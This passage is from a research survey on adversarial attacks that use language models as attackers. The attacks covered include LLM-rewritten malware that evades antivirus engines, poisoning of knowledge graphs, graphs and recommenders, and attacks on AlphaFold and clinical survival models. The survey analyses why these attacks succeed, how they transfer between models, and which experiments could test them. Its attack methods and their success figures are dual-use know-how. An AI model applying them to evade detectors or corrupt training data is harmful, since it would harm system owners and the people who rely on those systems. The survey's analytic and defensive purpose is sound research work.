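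*DeepRed* (2025) reports a much smaller effect. Very small changes that preserved the attack's function lowered detection rates by up to 20 per cent. The two results are not directly comparable, because *DeepRed* measured the drop in detection rate rather than the attack success rate, and the systems and permitted changes also differed. Still, the gap is a reason to be cautious about applying a success rate from one set of detectors to another.

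### What defenders can use

The need to preserve function limits what an attacker can change. A variant that passed the *LLMalMorph* test still made at least 96 per cent of the original's API calls in the same order. A detector that watches these calls while the program runs should therefore be more likely to recognise the variant than one that only examines the file, although the additional calls might make detection harder. The study did not test this, because the engines on both services rely mainly on known signatures and examining files without running them.

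Liu and colleagues recommend that code detectors use information about the order in which a program's steps run and how data moves between them. Inserted code may contain words typical of safe code, but it should not affect the flawed calculation. A detector could also remove code that has no effect before classifying the rest. Liu and colleagues expect that cleaning the input or combining several detectors would make their attack less successful, but they did not test any defence.

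Feng and Sakurai recommend that network defenders who use language models run fast conventional detectors first and reserve the language model for slower tasks, such as explaining an alert. They also recommend converting incoming data to a standard form and training the system on realistic evasion attempts. This training requires a reliable way to check that altered samples still work, because a detector trained on broken ones may learn to recognise files that no attacker would use.

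## What makes the attacks effective

Most of the attacks described so far used the language model for only part of the work. The table compares ten of these attacks. Each entry in the last column gives the rival's figure, then the attack's, from one representative test.

| Attack | What the model saw | What it decided | Results it received | What other code did | Strongest simple rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
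| LLMAtKGE | A shortlist of training facts | Which fact to delete | None | Filtered the facts | AnyBURL's rules: MRR 0.29 v 0.21 (lower is stronger) |
| BadGraph | A node's text, its neighbours and five distant nodes | Two link edits and a new title | None | Retrieved the distant nodes | Random links: accuracy 79.0 v 56.0 (lower is stronger) |
| AgentSA | The promoted item and the items on display | Personas, ratings and reviews | None | Supplied the items | Top ratings for popular items: 3.2% v 6.2% of users reached |
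| AGAS | The accounts' histories and the item's rank | Each account's role | The rank after each round | Submitted the ratings | Random ratings: 0.4% v 4.0% of users reached |
| LLM-attacker | Its earlier code | A function that picks the hostile vehicle | A success rate for each version | Planned the vehicle's path | Vehicle soonest to collide: 37.9% v 45.0% crashes |
| KG-ASG | One scene and a set of collision types | The collision and each vehicle's role | None | Shortlisted vehicles, planned paths, rejected invalid scenes | The same system without the model: 93.0% v 92.6% crashes |
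| ARCS | A description of the game | The adversary's reward | Training records | Trained the adversary, found critical states | Fixed reward with critical states: 59% v 65% success |
| L-AutoDA | Pairs of earlier functions | A rule for proposing pictures | Only through the choice of functions | Ran and scored the functions | Boundary Attack: 65.5% v 80.3% success |
| LLMalMorph | One source-code function at a time | A rewritten function | None | Reassembled the program | Malguise: detection rates within 6 points |
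| EaTVul | Features typical of safe code | The text of each passage | None | Searched for the best passages by query | Passages picked at random: 45% v 80% success |

Six of the ten language models never received a result from the target, so they relied on the prompt and their prior knowledge. The choices made by other code often affected the outcome as much as the language model's choices, and the shortlist is the clearest example.

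### How much the shortlist does

Suppose an attacker has 500 candidate edits, only one of which would change the target's answer. A filter cuts the list to five. It keeps the effective edit in 90 per cent of cases and ranks it first in 60 per cent. When the effective edit is on the shortlist, the language model picks it 80 per cent of the time.

| Method | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
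| Random choice from all 500 | 1/500 | 0.2% |
| Filter, then random choice | 0.9 × 1/5 | 18% |
| Filter alone, using its top candidate | – | 60% |
| Filter, then language model | 0.9 × 0.8 | 72% |

The full attack succeeds 360 times as often as random edits, but only 12 percentage points more often than the filter alone. A language model using this filter could succeed in at most 90 per cent of cases. A weaker model that found the effective edit in half of those cases would succeed 45 per cent of the time, which is less often than the filter alone.

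To measure what the language model adds, researchers therefore need to run three versions of an attack on the same targets: the filter alone, the filter with a random choice, and the filter with the language model. They also need enough targets, because with only 50, the 12-point gap in this example amounts to six attacks and could easily arise by chance. LLMAtKGE comes closest to this test. Its paper charts the results of the filter alone but does not include a random choice from the shortlist.

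### Knowledge from reference works

A language model's prior knowledge can substitute for reference material such as a medical classification. An attacker could also use that material directly, as several attacks without a language model do.

Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues (2024), in *SurvAttack*, attacked models that predict how long a hospital patient will go before developing acute kidney injury. Such models help doctors decide whom to treat first. The input is a list of diagnosis and drug codes from each visit, and the attacker may add, remove or replace codes. Any new code has to pass two checks:

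1. It must share a parent with an existing code in a medical ontology, a tree that groups related diseases or drugs.
2. Patients who have the existing code must also have the new one at least 75 per cent of the time. This excludes pairs such as type 1 and type 2 diabetes, which are neighbours in the tree but almost never occur together.

The attack then queries the target about each possible edit and gives it the score

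h = ΔF · exp(λ · SI)

where ΔF is the change in the predicted time, SI is the similarity between the old and new records, and λ sets the weight of similarity. A separate neural network, trained earlier on survival prediction, measures the similarity. The program makes the highest-scoring edits first and stops if similarity falls below 0.90.

The experimenters attacked the target on data from 3,549 patients and measured the c-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that the target puts in the right order. Random guessing gives about 0.5, and putting every pair in the wrong order gives 0.

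| Target | No attack | Random edits | Best adapted text attack | SurvAttack without similarity in the score | SurvAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoxCC | 0.711 | 0.641 | 0.098 | 0.092 | 0.084 |
| DeepSurv | 0.693 | 0.564 | 0.074 | 0.072 | 0.057 |
| N-MTLR | 0.624 | 0.475 | 0.192 | 0.299 | 0.059 |
| DeepHit | 0.653 | 0.332 | 0.079 | 0.070 | 0.069 |

The ontology probably explains little of this damage. On three of the four targets, attacks adapted from text classification came within 0.02 of SurvAttack. SurvAttack also uses the patients' true survival times to decide whose prediction to raise and whose to lower, which the random attack does not. The version in the fifth column still uses the ontology, so the experiment does not isolate the ontology's effect.

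The checks also do not guarantee a small change. In one case study, the attack made 11 edits to a record of 44 codes (two removals, four replacements and five additions) and cut the predicted time by 28 per cent. Heart attack was the diagnosis it added most often, in 12.4 per cent of attacks. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues themselves cite evidence that a heart attack makes acute kidney injury 2.6 times as likely, so a change in the target's prediction may have been justified when that diagnosis was added.

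### Substitution scores for proteins

Programs such as AlphaFold and RoseTTAFold predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. BLOSUM62, a standard table in biology, scores how readily one amino acid replaces another in evolution. Leucine scores 4 when paired with itself and 2 with the similar isoleucine, so replacing leucine with isoleucine gives a difference of 4 − 2 = 2. Replacing tryptophan with glycine gives 11 − (−2) = 13. The distance between two sequences is the sum of these differences.

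In *On the Robustness of AlphaFold*, Alkhouri, Jha and colleagues (2023) used this distance to limit how much an attack could change a protein's sequence. They proved that finding a sufficiently damaging sequence within such a limit is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Their attack therefore used a simple random search. For each of 111 proteins related to COVID-19, it drew 20 random sequences that differed from the original in at most five positions and by a distance of at most 20. It ran AlphaFold on all 20 and kept the one whose predicted shape differed most from the original's.

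The average shift was 14.78 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), whereas natural proteins that share half their sequence usually match to within about one ångström. However, Alkhouri and colleagues compared one prediction with another rather than with a measured structure, and a few badly placed sections can inflate this measure.

Careful selection accounts for only part of the shift. In five proteins with detailed results, the average random sequence moved the prediction 60 to 71 per cent as far as the most damaging of the 20. The substitution scores weakened the attack by keeping the edits biologically modest, and did not help to find damaging ones. When the researchers raised the permitted distance from 20 to 40 for six proteins, the shift grew in every case.

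Fragility also varies widely between proteins. *Protein Folding Neural Networks Are Not Robust* (Jha, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2021) applied the same limit of 20 to RoseTTAFold and found shifts from 0.119 to 34.162 ångströms. The predictions that shifted most tended to be for proteins that RoseTTAFold had already predicted poorly.

*AF2-Mutation* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2023) searched with feedback instead of substitution scores. Its evolutionary program could replace, delete or insert three amino acids. The program kept 32 candidates and improved them over four generations, using the real structure to measure AlphaFold's error. AlphaFold normally begins with a slow search for related sequences, so the program reused the original search results with small adjustments. With this shortcut, the attack lowered accuracy by 33.28 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers ran the full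 search for related sequences on the final candidates, the loss was only 10.76 points, so about two thirds of the apparent damage had come from exploiting the shortcut.

According to the paper, the attack lowered accuracy by 12.33 points more than random edits with the same number of attempts. That difference is larger than the total loss of 10.76 points, so the comparison probably also used the shortcut.

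*SurvAttack* and the AlphaFold study by Alkhouri and colleagues used reference material to limit which edits were allowed, then used the target's answers to find the harmful ones. The language models in LLMAtKGE and BadGraph had to predict which edits would be harmful without seeing the target's answers. Because of this difference, the published figures cannot show whether reference material or a language model is the better source of knowledge. An experimenter could test this by having a language model propose 20 protein sequences within the same budget and comparing the most harmful of them with the most harmful of 20 random ones.

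### Do language models learn from results?

An attack can improve over many rounds even if the language model ignores every result. L-AutoDA, for example, keeps the best functions and discards the rest, so it would improve as long as the model kept proposing varied functions. Experimenters can test whether the model uses the results by giving it false ones.

Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, did this in a search for "hits", genes that strongly affect a trait such as the production of an immune signal. In each of five rounds, the language model chose 128 genes to switch off. It then received either the true results or the same results shuffled among the genes. The table gives the average number of hits over five runs. The random column is an estimate that assumes 18,000 genes, slightly fewer than the datasets contain.

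| Data | Random choice | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: true | shuffled | Llama 3.1 8B: true | shuffled | Qwen2 7B: true | shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | 23 | 59.4 | 57.6 | 39.4 | 37.0 | 33.2 | 29.0 |
| IFNG | 33 | 78.8 | 79.4 | 44.0 | 51.0 | 26.2 | 32.4 |
| Carnevale | 34 | 43.8 | 42.0 | 32.4 | 31.6 | 27.2 | 29.0 |
| Sanchez | 33 | 31.6 | 33.8 | 23.2 | 30.8 | 26.4 | 24.2 |
| Sanchez Down | 33 | 51.8 | 57.6 | 43.6 | 45.0 | 26.0 | 35.4 |

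True results led to more hits in only 6 of the 15 comparisons. Claude clearly beat random choice on most datasets, so it had useful prior knowledge, but it gained nothing measurable from feedback. Qwen2 did worse than random choice on four of the five datasets.

Gupta and colleagues also tested Linear UCB, a standard method that fits a simple formula to the results so far and favours genes that look promising or uncertain. They represented each gene with a vector taken from the language model, so the method could use some of the same knowledge. Linear UCB found more hits than Qwen2 on all five datasets and more than Llama on three.

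Newer models do seem to use feedback, but only a little. Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026), in *Biology-in-the-loop*, ran a similar search on 20 gene experiments, with ten rounds of 100 genes, and withheld the results in the control. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 4.71 times as many hits as chance would predict when it saw the results and 4.38 times as many when it did not. GLM-5.1 found 4.00 and 3.65 times as many. Both models kept about nine tenths of their advantage over chance without feedback. The selection of experiments probably favoured prior knowledge, because it excluded those on which Gemini 3.1 Pro had done very poorly in an earlier benchmark.

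The same study trained a small specialised network on 1,349 past experiments to choose genes based on earlier results. Alone, it scored 4.83, about the same as the best language model. When Gemini chose the genes for the first three rounds and the network chose them for the other seven, the score rose to 5.67. An attacker could similarly have a language model suggest the first edits and a search program choose the rest.

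Zeng and Luo (2026), in *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?*, tested a stronger model on a task closer to ARCS, where the language model revises a design between rounds. For six rounds on each of 36 datasets, Claude Opus 5 adjusted the settings of a program that predicts how well protein variants function and chose how to select variants for measurement. An ordinary program rejected any change to the predictor, whether Claude's or random, that didn't improve the predictor's score on the data already measured.

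On the main measure, a transformed rank correlation, Opus 5 scored 0.008 lower than random changes, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.034 to +0.018. It was better at picking out the best variants, scoring 39.1 per cent against 35.9. But a single recommendation from Opus 5 in the first round, with no later revision, scored 39.0 per cent. Replacing its detailed reports with a single number made almost no difference to the main measure. The intervals are too wide to rule out a small benefit from feedback.

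Opus 5 was more useful when it had less to decide. When the measurements were chosen at random, its changes to the predictor raised the main measure by 0.043 compared with leaving the predictor unchanged. Zeng and Luo did not test whether a single recommendation would have produced the same gain in that setting.

Two other studies also found limited benefits from feedback. In *FGSS-BO* (2026), a language model helped optimise the growth of retinal cells, and shuffling part of its feedback had no clear effect on the best result. However, another component still received the true results, so the test was mild. In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026), Gemini 2.5 models and GPT-5 made limited use of a teacher's written comments on hard reasoning problems, although larger models generally did better.

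None of these experiments involved an attack, but the shuffling test would suit AGAS, LLM-attacker and ARCS. Experimenters could shuffle the scores in the prompt while the program still selected by the true scores. If the final attack were just as strong, the improvement would have come from repeated attempts and selection, and the attacker could leave the scores out of the prompt.

### Cost per successful edit

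A cheap attempt can still be a poor bargain if it rarely works or needs a lot of preparation. If preparation costs S, each of n attempts costs c, and a share p of them succeed, then

cost per success = (S + nc) / (np)

BadGraph needs little preparation and costs about $0.0009 per node. It lowers the accuracy of the graph network with SBERT features on Cora by 31 points, so each additional wrong answer costs roughly $0.003. L-AutoDA, by contrast, can use up to 12.8 million queries before the first real attack. If all of these went to the target, the attacker would have to attack about 5,700 pictures before L-AutoDA used fewer queries per success than the Boundary Attack.

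Good guesses help more when each query takes longer. SurvAttack took about 18 seconds per patient, or nearly 18 hours for the whole test group. The attack on AlphaFold took 0.86 days per protein, or roughly an hour for each sequence. If a language model could find an equally damaging sequence in 5 attempts instead of 20, it would save more than 15 hours per protein. Against an image classifier that answers in milliseconds, the same reduction would hardly matter unless the owner limited or monitored queries.

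### Stronger attacker models

Most of the attacks in the opening table used models that are now old, such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3, so their scores are not an upper limit for the models of late 2026. The gene searches suggest how much the choice of model can matter. When given results, Qwen3.6-27B scored 2.65 times chance and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 4.81 times chance. Part of the gap may come from incomplete answers, because the scoring penalises a model that names too few genes or invents them. Extra training on the task raised Qwen's score to 3.69, so an attacker with a small open model could make up some of the difference.

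A more expensive model is not always the better choice. In Zeng and Luo's experiments, Opus 5 beat Sonnet 5 by 0.035 on the main measure and the smaller Haiku 4.5 by 0.030, so Haiku scored slightly higher than Sonnet. Failed calls and invalid settings also contribute to these gaps.

A stronger model probably helps least when it only picks from a short list. In BadGraph, for example, the choice of language model mattered less than the program that retrieved the candidates. A stronger model has more room to help when it writes malware variants or search procedures, because no shortlist limits what it can propose. Researchers could measure the effect of a stronger model by rerunning a published attack with a current model and the same filter, prompt and target.

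## When success depends on knowledge shared with the target

An attacker model that receives no results from the target has to predict which edit will do the most harm. In effect, it ranks the candidate edits, and the attacker makes the top one. The attack works to the extent that this ranking matches the edits' true effects on the target, so a stronger language model helps only if it improves that match. The edit budget determines which part of the ranking matters.

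### Five edits and two rankings

Suppose a museum trains a model to fill gaps in a collection of facts about painters. The model correctly predicts that Ilse Varn belonged to the Northlight group, scoring this answer 0.30 above the next-best one. An attacker can delete one training fact before the museum retrains the model. The table shows how much each deletion would reduce this lead and how two attacker models rank the deletions. The attacker cannot see the reductions.

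| Fact to delete | Fall in the lead | True rank | Model A's rank | Model B's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varn exhibited at the Kell Gallery | 0.50 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Varn signed the group's manifesto | 0.20 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Varn studied under the group's founder | 0.15 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Varn painted harbours | 0.10 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Varn was born in 1884 | 0.05 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

Model B changes the answer by deleting the gallery fact, even though its ranking has a rank correlation of 0 with the true order, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Model A's rank correlation is 0.9, but it deletes the manifesto fact, which leaves the answer unchanged and lowers the lead by 0.20, the same as a random choice would on average.

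If the attacker could make two deletions and their effects simply added up, model A would lower the lead by 0.70 and model B by 0.55. A useful measure of agreement therefore has to look at the edits that the attacker would really make:

agreement = (effect of the chosen edits − average effect of random edits) / (effect of the best edits − average effect of random edits)

For one deletion, this gives 0 for model A and 1 for model B. The value is negative if the attacker model does worse than chance. Calculating it requires knowing the true effect of every candidate, so in a poisoning attack the experimenters have to retrain the target once for each candidate.

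Success also depends on how fragile the target is. If the right answer had led by only 0.12, three of the five deletions would have changed the target's answer, so a random choice would have worked more than half the time.

### What research on transfer explains

Researchers have long studied a similar kind of agreement in attacks designed on a surrogate and then used on a target. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, altered pictures of handwritten digits to fool one classifier and counted how many also fooled another. They first compared classifiers of the same type, each trained on a separate set of 10,000 pictures. Pictures made to fool one logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted pixel values, fooled the others more than 94 per cent of the time. For neural networks, the lowest rate was 49 per cent.

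Transfer between different types of model varied much more. A decision tree misclassified 47 to 89 per cent of the altered pictures, and a neural network 0.8 to 38 per cent, depending on which model the attacker had designed them for. The lowest figures may be partly due to weaker attacks, because the changes designed for decision trees were on average about a tenth as large as the others.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a formula that accounts for some of this variation. For a small change of size ε, the increase in the target's loss is approximately

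ΔL = ε × ‖g‖ × cos θ

where g is the gradient of the target's loss and θ is the angle between that gradient and the surrogate's. If ε is 0.1, the gradient has length 5 and cos θ is 0.6, the loss rises by 0.3. An attacker with the target's own gradient would raise it by 0.5. The length of the gradient measures the target's fragility, and the cosine measures how well the surrogate agrees with it.

Transfer also depends on how stable the surrogate is. If a surrogate's loss changes a lot when it is trained on a different sample of the same data, the attacker may exploit a weakness that only that surrogate has. Demontis and colleagues found that simpler models are usually more stable and make better surrogates, which fits the high transfer rates for logistic regression. They tested their account on digits, faces and Android malware. The same derivation covers poisoning if the loss is the target's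 loss on clean data after training.

Much of this applies to a language model that attacks without feedback. It has no gradient for a link or a title, so its ranking of edits replaces the cosine. The target's fragility matters in the same way, and random edits give a rough measure of it. A language model that changes its choice whenever someone rewords the prompt resembles an unstable surrogate. Rewording BadGraph's prompts made little difference, though a stable ranking can still be wrong.

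How much agreement an attack needs also depends on its goal. According to the survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), work on large image classifiers in 2017 found that attacks often transfer to a second model if any wrong answer counts, but rarely make that model give the wrong answer the attacker chose. The two goals are the same for a detector with only two answers, such as "malware" and "harmless". BadGraph's formal goal is a chosen wrong class, but Chen and colleagues measured accuracy, so any wrong class counted as a success.

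### Why the form of the edit is not enough

Whether an attack transfers also depends on where the attacker makes the change. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compares changes to a model's input with changes to its internal representation, the numbers it computes between input and output. It considers two networks that always give the same output, but the second network's representation is a rotated or mirrored version of the first's. Any change to the input affects both networks equally. If the attacker instead finds the most damaging change to the first network's representation and adds the same numbers to the second's, the harm to the second network is cos θ times the harm to the first, where θ depends on the rotation.

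For a random rotation of a representation with H numbers, the average size of that cosine is about √(2/(πH)). When H is 500, this is about 0.036, so the second network's output would typically move less than 4 per cent as far. Half of the time it would move in the harmless direction.

An experiment on ten image classifiers gave a similar result. The classifiers had the same design and training data and differed only in their random starting values. Changes to the pictures fooled unseen classifiers about as often as, or slightly less often than, the classifiers used to design the attack. Changes to the internal representation rarely worked on an unseen classifier. The exceptions mostly involved the first layer, where the classifiers had probably diverged least.

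Language-model attackers change words, links and facts, so their edits reach every target in the same form. But the proof of perfect transfer assumes two networks that compute the same function, and Papernot and colleagues describe transfer between models trained for the same task. A language model is trained to predict text and usually has not been trained on the target's task, so any agreement between its ranking of edits and the target's must have another cause.

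### Four sources of agreement

The attacker model and the target may have learned the same facts. A language model trained on WordNet could recall which words WordNet links to "feverish", even if the prompt omits them. This would help it infer that the target's prediction has other support and would remain after a particular deletion.

The attacker model and the target may also interpret text in similar ways. If the target uses a pretrained encoder to turn titles into vectors, a title that the attacker model associates with genetics will probably get a vector close to those of other genetics titles. The attacker model doesn't need to remember the particular paper.

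Shared general reading ability seems to matter more than how closely the two models are related. Zhang and colleagues tested an extreme case, in which the target classifiers were also language models. When Qwen3.6-27B rewrote the nodes' texts, Qwen3-8B, from the same family, lost about 23 per cent of its accuracy, and so did Llama 3.1 8B, from a different company. Vicuna-7B, an older and weaker model, lost 16 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger models rely more on a text's meaning and are therefore easier to mislead with it.

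Chen and colleagues also had a model attack itself. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy in classifying the papers in Cora fell to 16.3 per cent when it had designed the edits itself, 17.0 per cent when Llama 4 had and 19.3 per cent when Qwen-Plus had. Qwen, by contrast, was slightly more accurate against Qwen-Plus's edits than against those of the other two attackers. Random guessing among Cora's seven classes would give 14.3 per cent, so a better-matched attacker had little room to do more damage.

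Another possible source is a regularity of the domain. For example, people usually have the nationality of the country where they were born. This pattern connects two relations, birthplace and nationality, and does not depend on the name of any person or country. The attacker model can learn it from general text and the target can learn it from its own table, even if they have no individual facts in common.

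*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) offers indirect evidence that regularities in the data can make separate models vulnerable to the same attacks. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap in ways an attacker can exploit. The study compared pairs of models trained from different random starting points. When correlations ran across the features as a whole, 98 per cent of attacks on one model worked on the other. The figure was 33 per cent when features were correlated only within pairs, and 5 per cent when they were uncorrelated. Common structure in the data apparently led the models to arrange their features alike. The evidence is indirect because both models in each pair learned from the same kind of data, whereas a language model learns a domain's regularities from text.

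The last source is the prompt. An attacker model may choose well because someone has put the relevant data in its prompt, which is access to the target's data rather than shared knowledge. Any program given the same file could use it. The owner could prevent this by keeping the file secret, but cannot take back what a language model has already learned.

LLMAtKGE relies heavily on data from the target's own graph. Its prompt lists the graph's training facts, and Li and colleagues took the worked examples from the graph's validation set, which they did not use for training or final tests. The explanation in a worked example may come from ChatGPT-5, a more capable model than the attacker. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the filter on the graph, which took about three hours for WN18RR and eight hours for FB15k-237.

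Li and colleagues print a long piece of reasoning as an example of hesitation, and it shows how much the worked example can matter. The target triple was (throbbing, derivationally related form, throb). The attacker model compared the reverse fact with what it treated as an exact copy of the target triple. It returned several times to the worked example, where the reverse fact had been the right choice, and ended by writing "I'm not sure". The reasoning drew on the meanings of "throb" and "throbbing", but no part of it depended on recalling what WordNet contains. This is only weak evidence, because written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what determines a model's choice.

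### Did memory of WordNet make WN18RR easier?

Li and colleagues give two reasons why LLMAtKGE worked much better on WN18RR than on FB15k-237: facts in FB15k-237 have more neighbours to support them, and the language model had learned much of WordNet's content in pretraining. Only the second reason involves shared knowledge. If it is correct, the difference between the two graphs should be much larger for a language model than for an attacker that was not pretrained on WordNet.

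AnyBURL is a useful comparison because it learns rules from the graph alone and would work just as well if every name were a number. Averaged over the four targets, its deletions lowered MRR by 0.50 more than random deletions on WN18RR and by 0.05 more on FB15k-237. LLMAtKGE's deletions lowered MRR by 0.53 and 0.07 more than random deletions, respectively. Before rounding, the difference between the graphs was 0.445 for AnyBURL and 0.463 for LLMAtKGE. That difference was only 0.018 larger for the language model, which is too little to support an explanation based mainly on memory, especially with no repeated runs.

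Reverse facts explain the pattern better. A program that deleted the reverse fact whenever one existed would delete the same fact as the attacker model in the fever example, without using any knowledge about fevers. Li and colleagues mention reverse facts when they discuss additions, but not when they compare deletions on the two graphs.

The experiments with entity descriptions also fit poorly with the memory explanation. If the language models already knew the descriptions, repeating them should have changed little. Instead, adding the descriptions weakened the attacker model's choices when the prompt had no worked example, and made the filter's choices much more damaging. The two results are not strictly contradictory, because the filter and the attacker are different models, and a model may know a definition without using it when it turns a triple into a vector.

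Language models are also trained on a great deal of text about the films, actors and sports teams in FB15k-237. The memory explanation therefore holds only if the attacker model recalls WordNet better than these subjects, and Li and colleagues did not measure its recall of either graph.

Memory may still have contributed a little. On WN18RR, AnyBURL achieved 85 to 89 per cent of LLMAtKGE's advantage over random deletion against DistMult, ComplEx and ConvE. The rest could come from remembered facts, but it could equally come from the meaning of the words, the worked example or the fine-tuned filter. Against TransE, AnyBURL did more damage than LLMAtKGE, so there was no remaining advantage to explain.

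### What BadGraph's encoders can and cannot show

BadGraph seems to offer a test of whether an attack is stronger when the attacker and target represent text similarly. The attacker prepares the edits without knowing the target's encoder, and Chen and colleagues then apply them to targets with different encoders. TF-IDF only counts and weights words, whereas SBERT represents meaning, as a language model does to some extent. If this similarity were the main reason the attack succeeds, the edits should consistently do more damage to targets with SBERT than to those with TF-IDF.

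The attacks lowered accuracy more with SBERT than with TF-IDF on Cora, but not on the other two graphs. The version that rewrites only titles gives the cleanest comparison because it doesn't edit links. Averaged over the target networks, it lowered accuracy on Cora by 3.6 points with TF-IDF and 9.7 with SBERT. The drops were 3.9 and 2.5 points on Arxiv, and 6.5 and 2.1 on Products.

These figures show that an attack can work well on a target that does not represent meaning. One reason may be that the attacker model puts a keyword from another category into each title. TF-IDF gives rare words a high weight, so one such keyword can considerably change the features of a short product name. The attacker model and the target then only need to associate the same word with the same category.

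The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the attacker and target processing text similarly, because a different encoder changes both how well the attacker's ranking agrees with the target and how fragile the target is. In the formula from Demontis and colleagues, both the cosine and the length of the gradient may differ. The attack could harm SBERT more on Cora because SBERT agrees with the attacker model, or because any change to a short title shifts its vectors a lot.

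Random link edits cannot distinguish these explanations because they do not change the text. The rival attacks cannot either, because most of them chose their edits on a surrogate that represents text by its words, which is closer to TF-IDF than to SBERT. A larger lead for BadGraph on SBERT targets could therefore mean that its rivals were weaker there.

Experimenters could test each encoder on three sets of titles: some rewritten by the language model, some in which a simple program inserted a typical word from the wrong category, and some with a random word inserted. The third set would measure how easily a random word disrupts each encoder. If the language model's lead over the simple program were larger with SBERT than with the other encoders on several graphs, that would be good evidence that the attack benefits when the language model and the encoder process text similarly.

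### Tests that would separate the sources

A renaming test works best on a knowledge graph, because models such as TransE and DistMult receive only an identifying number for each entity, never its name. Experimenters could replace "feverish" and "pyrexia" with codes such as E17 and E802 in everything given to the attacker model and the filter. Each edit would still have the same effect on the target, so any loss of attack strength would come from the attacker's side.

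The experimenters could then replace the names of relations too, changing "derivationally related form" to R3, for example. A separate test would use a graph of facts that became public after the attacker model's training ended. The table shows how each test should affect an attack that relies on only one source of agreement, assuming the newer graph has a similar structure.

| Source of agreement | Codes for entities | Codes for entities and relations | Newer data |
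|---|---|---|---|
| The same facts | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker |
| Similar reading of text | Weaker | Weaker | Unchanged |
| Regularities of the domain | Unchanged | Weaker | Unchanged |
| Data in the prompt | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Reverse facts would remain visible under any code, since (E802, R3, E17) is the reverse of (E17, R3, E802). If LLMAtKGE succeeds on WN18RR mainly by finding such pairs, it should do almost as well with codes. The worked example would also need codes, and the experimenters should run the test with and without that example.

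A newer graph may have fewer reverse facts or more neighbours per entity, which would change the result for any attacker. The fair measure is the change in the language model's lead over AnyBURL, since both face the same graph. Experimenters also need to know when the model's training data ends, which can be long before its release. Ma and colleagues used a newer graph to check the encoders on the target's side, and the same precaution would be useful for the attacker.

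Experimenters could also measure what the attacker model remembers by removing the candidates and asking it to complete each training fact. They could then compare the attack's success on facts the model recalls with its success on facts it does not. A simple comparison could be misleading, because well-known facts may also be easier to attack for other reasons. Suppose attacks succeed 90 per cent of the time when a reverse fact exists and 20 per cent of the time otherwise, regardless of what the model remembers. If 90 of 100 recalled facts have a reverse fact but only 50 of 100 forgotten facts do, the expected success rate is 83 per cent on recalled facts and 55 per cent on forgotten ones, even though recall has no effect on the attack.

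| | With a reverse fact | Without | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 recalled facts | 90 | 10 | 81 + 2 = 83 |
| 100 forgotten facts | 50 | 50 | 45 + 10 = 55 |

Recall appears to add 28 percentage points, although it has no effect. To measure its effect correctly, the experimenters would have to compare recalled facts with forgotten ones separately for facts that have a reverse fact and facts that don't, preferably among facts with similar numbers of neighbours.

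False descriptions, such as calling pyrexia a kind of riverboat, could help test whether the attacker model follows the prompt or its memory. If the model's choice stayed the same, it might be relying on memory or using only the pattern of the facts. Using codes at the same time would rule out memory, so any difference between the results with true and false descriptions would measure how much the model relies on the descriptions.

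Li et al. and Chen et al. varied prompts, filters and models but reported none of these four tests. Renaming is the easiest of the four to run on LLMAtKGE, since the experimenters could reuse the same graphs and training settings.

### When queries or general methods are enough

An attacker who can test edits on the target has less need to predict their effects. Papernot and colleagues attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google with only 800 queries each. They trained a logistic regression surrogate on the labels the target returned, used it to design altered inputs, and sent those to the target. Amazon's classifier mislabelled 96.2 per cent of them and Google's 88.9 per cent.

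Even a few tests can make up for errors in a ranking. If the attacker in the museum example could try the deletions one at a time, they would reach the gallery fact on the second attempt with model A's order, compared with the third on average with a random order. In a poisoning attack, however, such tests take a lot of compute because the target has to be retrained each time.

General attack algorithms, such as L-AutoDA's search procedure, also need little knowledge of the target's subject because they get their information about the target by querying it.

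Shared knowledge also matters less when most edits do harm. A language model can appear to understand the target when it has only avoided the few harmless edits, as it would in the museum example with a lead of 0.12.

### When prior knowledge misleads

A target may rely on a shortcut, a pattern that gives the right answers in its data for a reason nobody would expect. The museum's model depends mostly on whether a painter is recorded at the Kell Gallery, perhaps because nearly every painter recorded there belonged to the Northlight group. Model A treats a signature on the manifesto as better evidence of membership, which is correct as art history but doesn't match how the target classifies painters.

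Such cases may be common. The 2020 survey quotes a 2019 study that describes adversarial vulnerability as a property of the data set, because models learn patterns in it that are useful but easily disturbed. This would explain why attacks transfer between models of different designs trained on similar data. It also suggests a weakness in attacker models that work from names and meanings. A surrogate trained on the museum's data would probably learn to rely on the gallery too, but a language model would have no basis for inferring this unless the prompt included enough examples.

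An edit meant to harm the target sometimes improves it. Zhang and colleagues used a surrogate graph network to prepare link edits on History, a graph of books, and tested them on TEA-GLM, which passes information about the graph to a language model that gives the answer. The edits raised TEA-GLM's accuracy from 29.1 to 36.9 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such targets may rely more on a node's own text when the information from its neighbours is corrupted. The surrogate had correctly identified links that mattered to a graph network, but TEA-GLM may have been more accurate without them.

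A language model that ranks edits by how closely two texts are related could make the same mistake, although no language model chose those links. An attacker without feedback could look for the mistake by training two surrogates of different designs and checking whether the proposed edits harm both. This check would miss a shortcut that the target learned from data unlike the attacker's.
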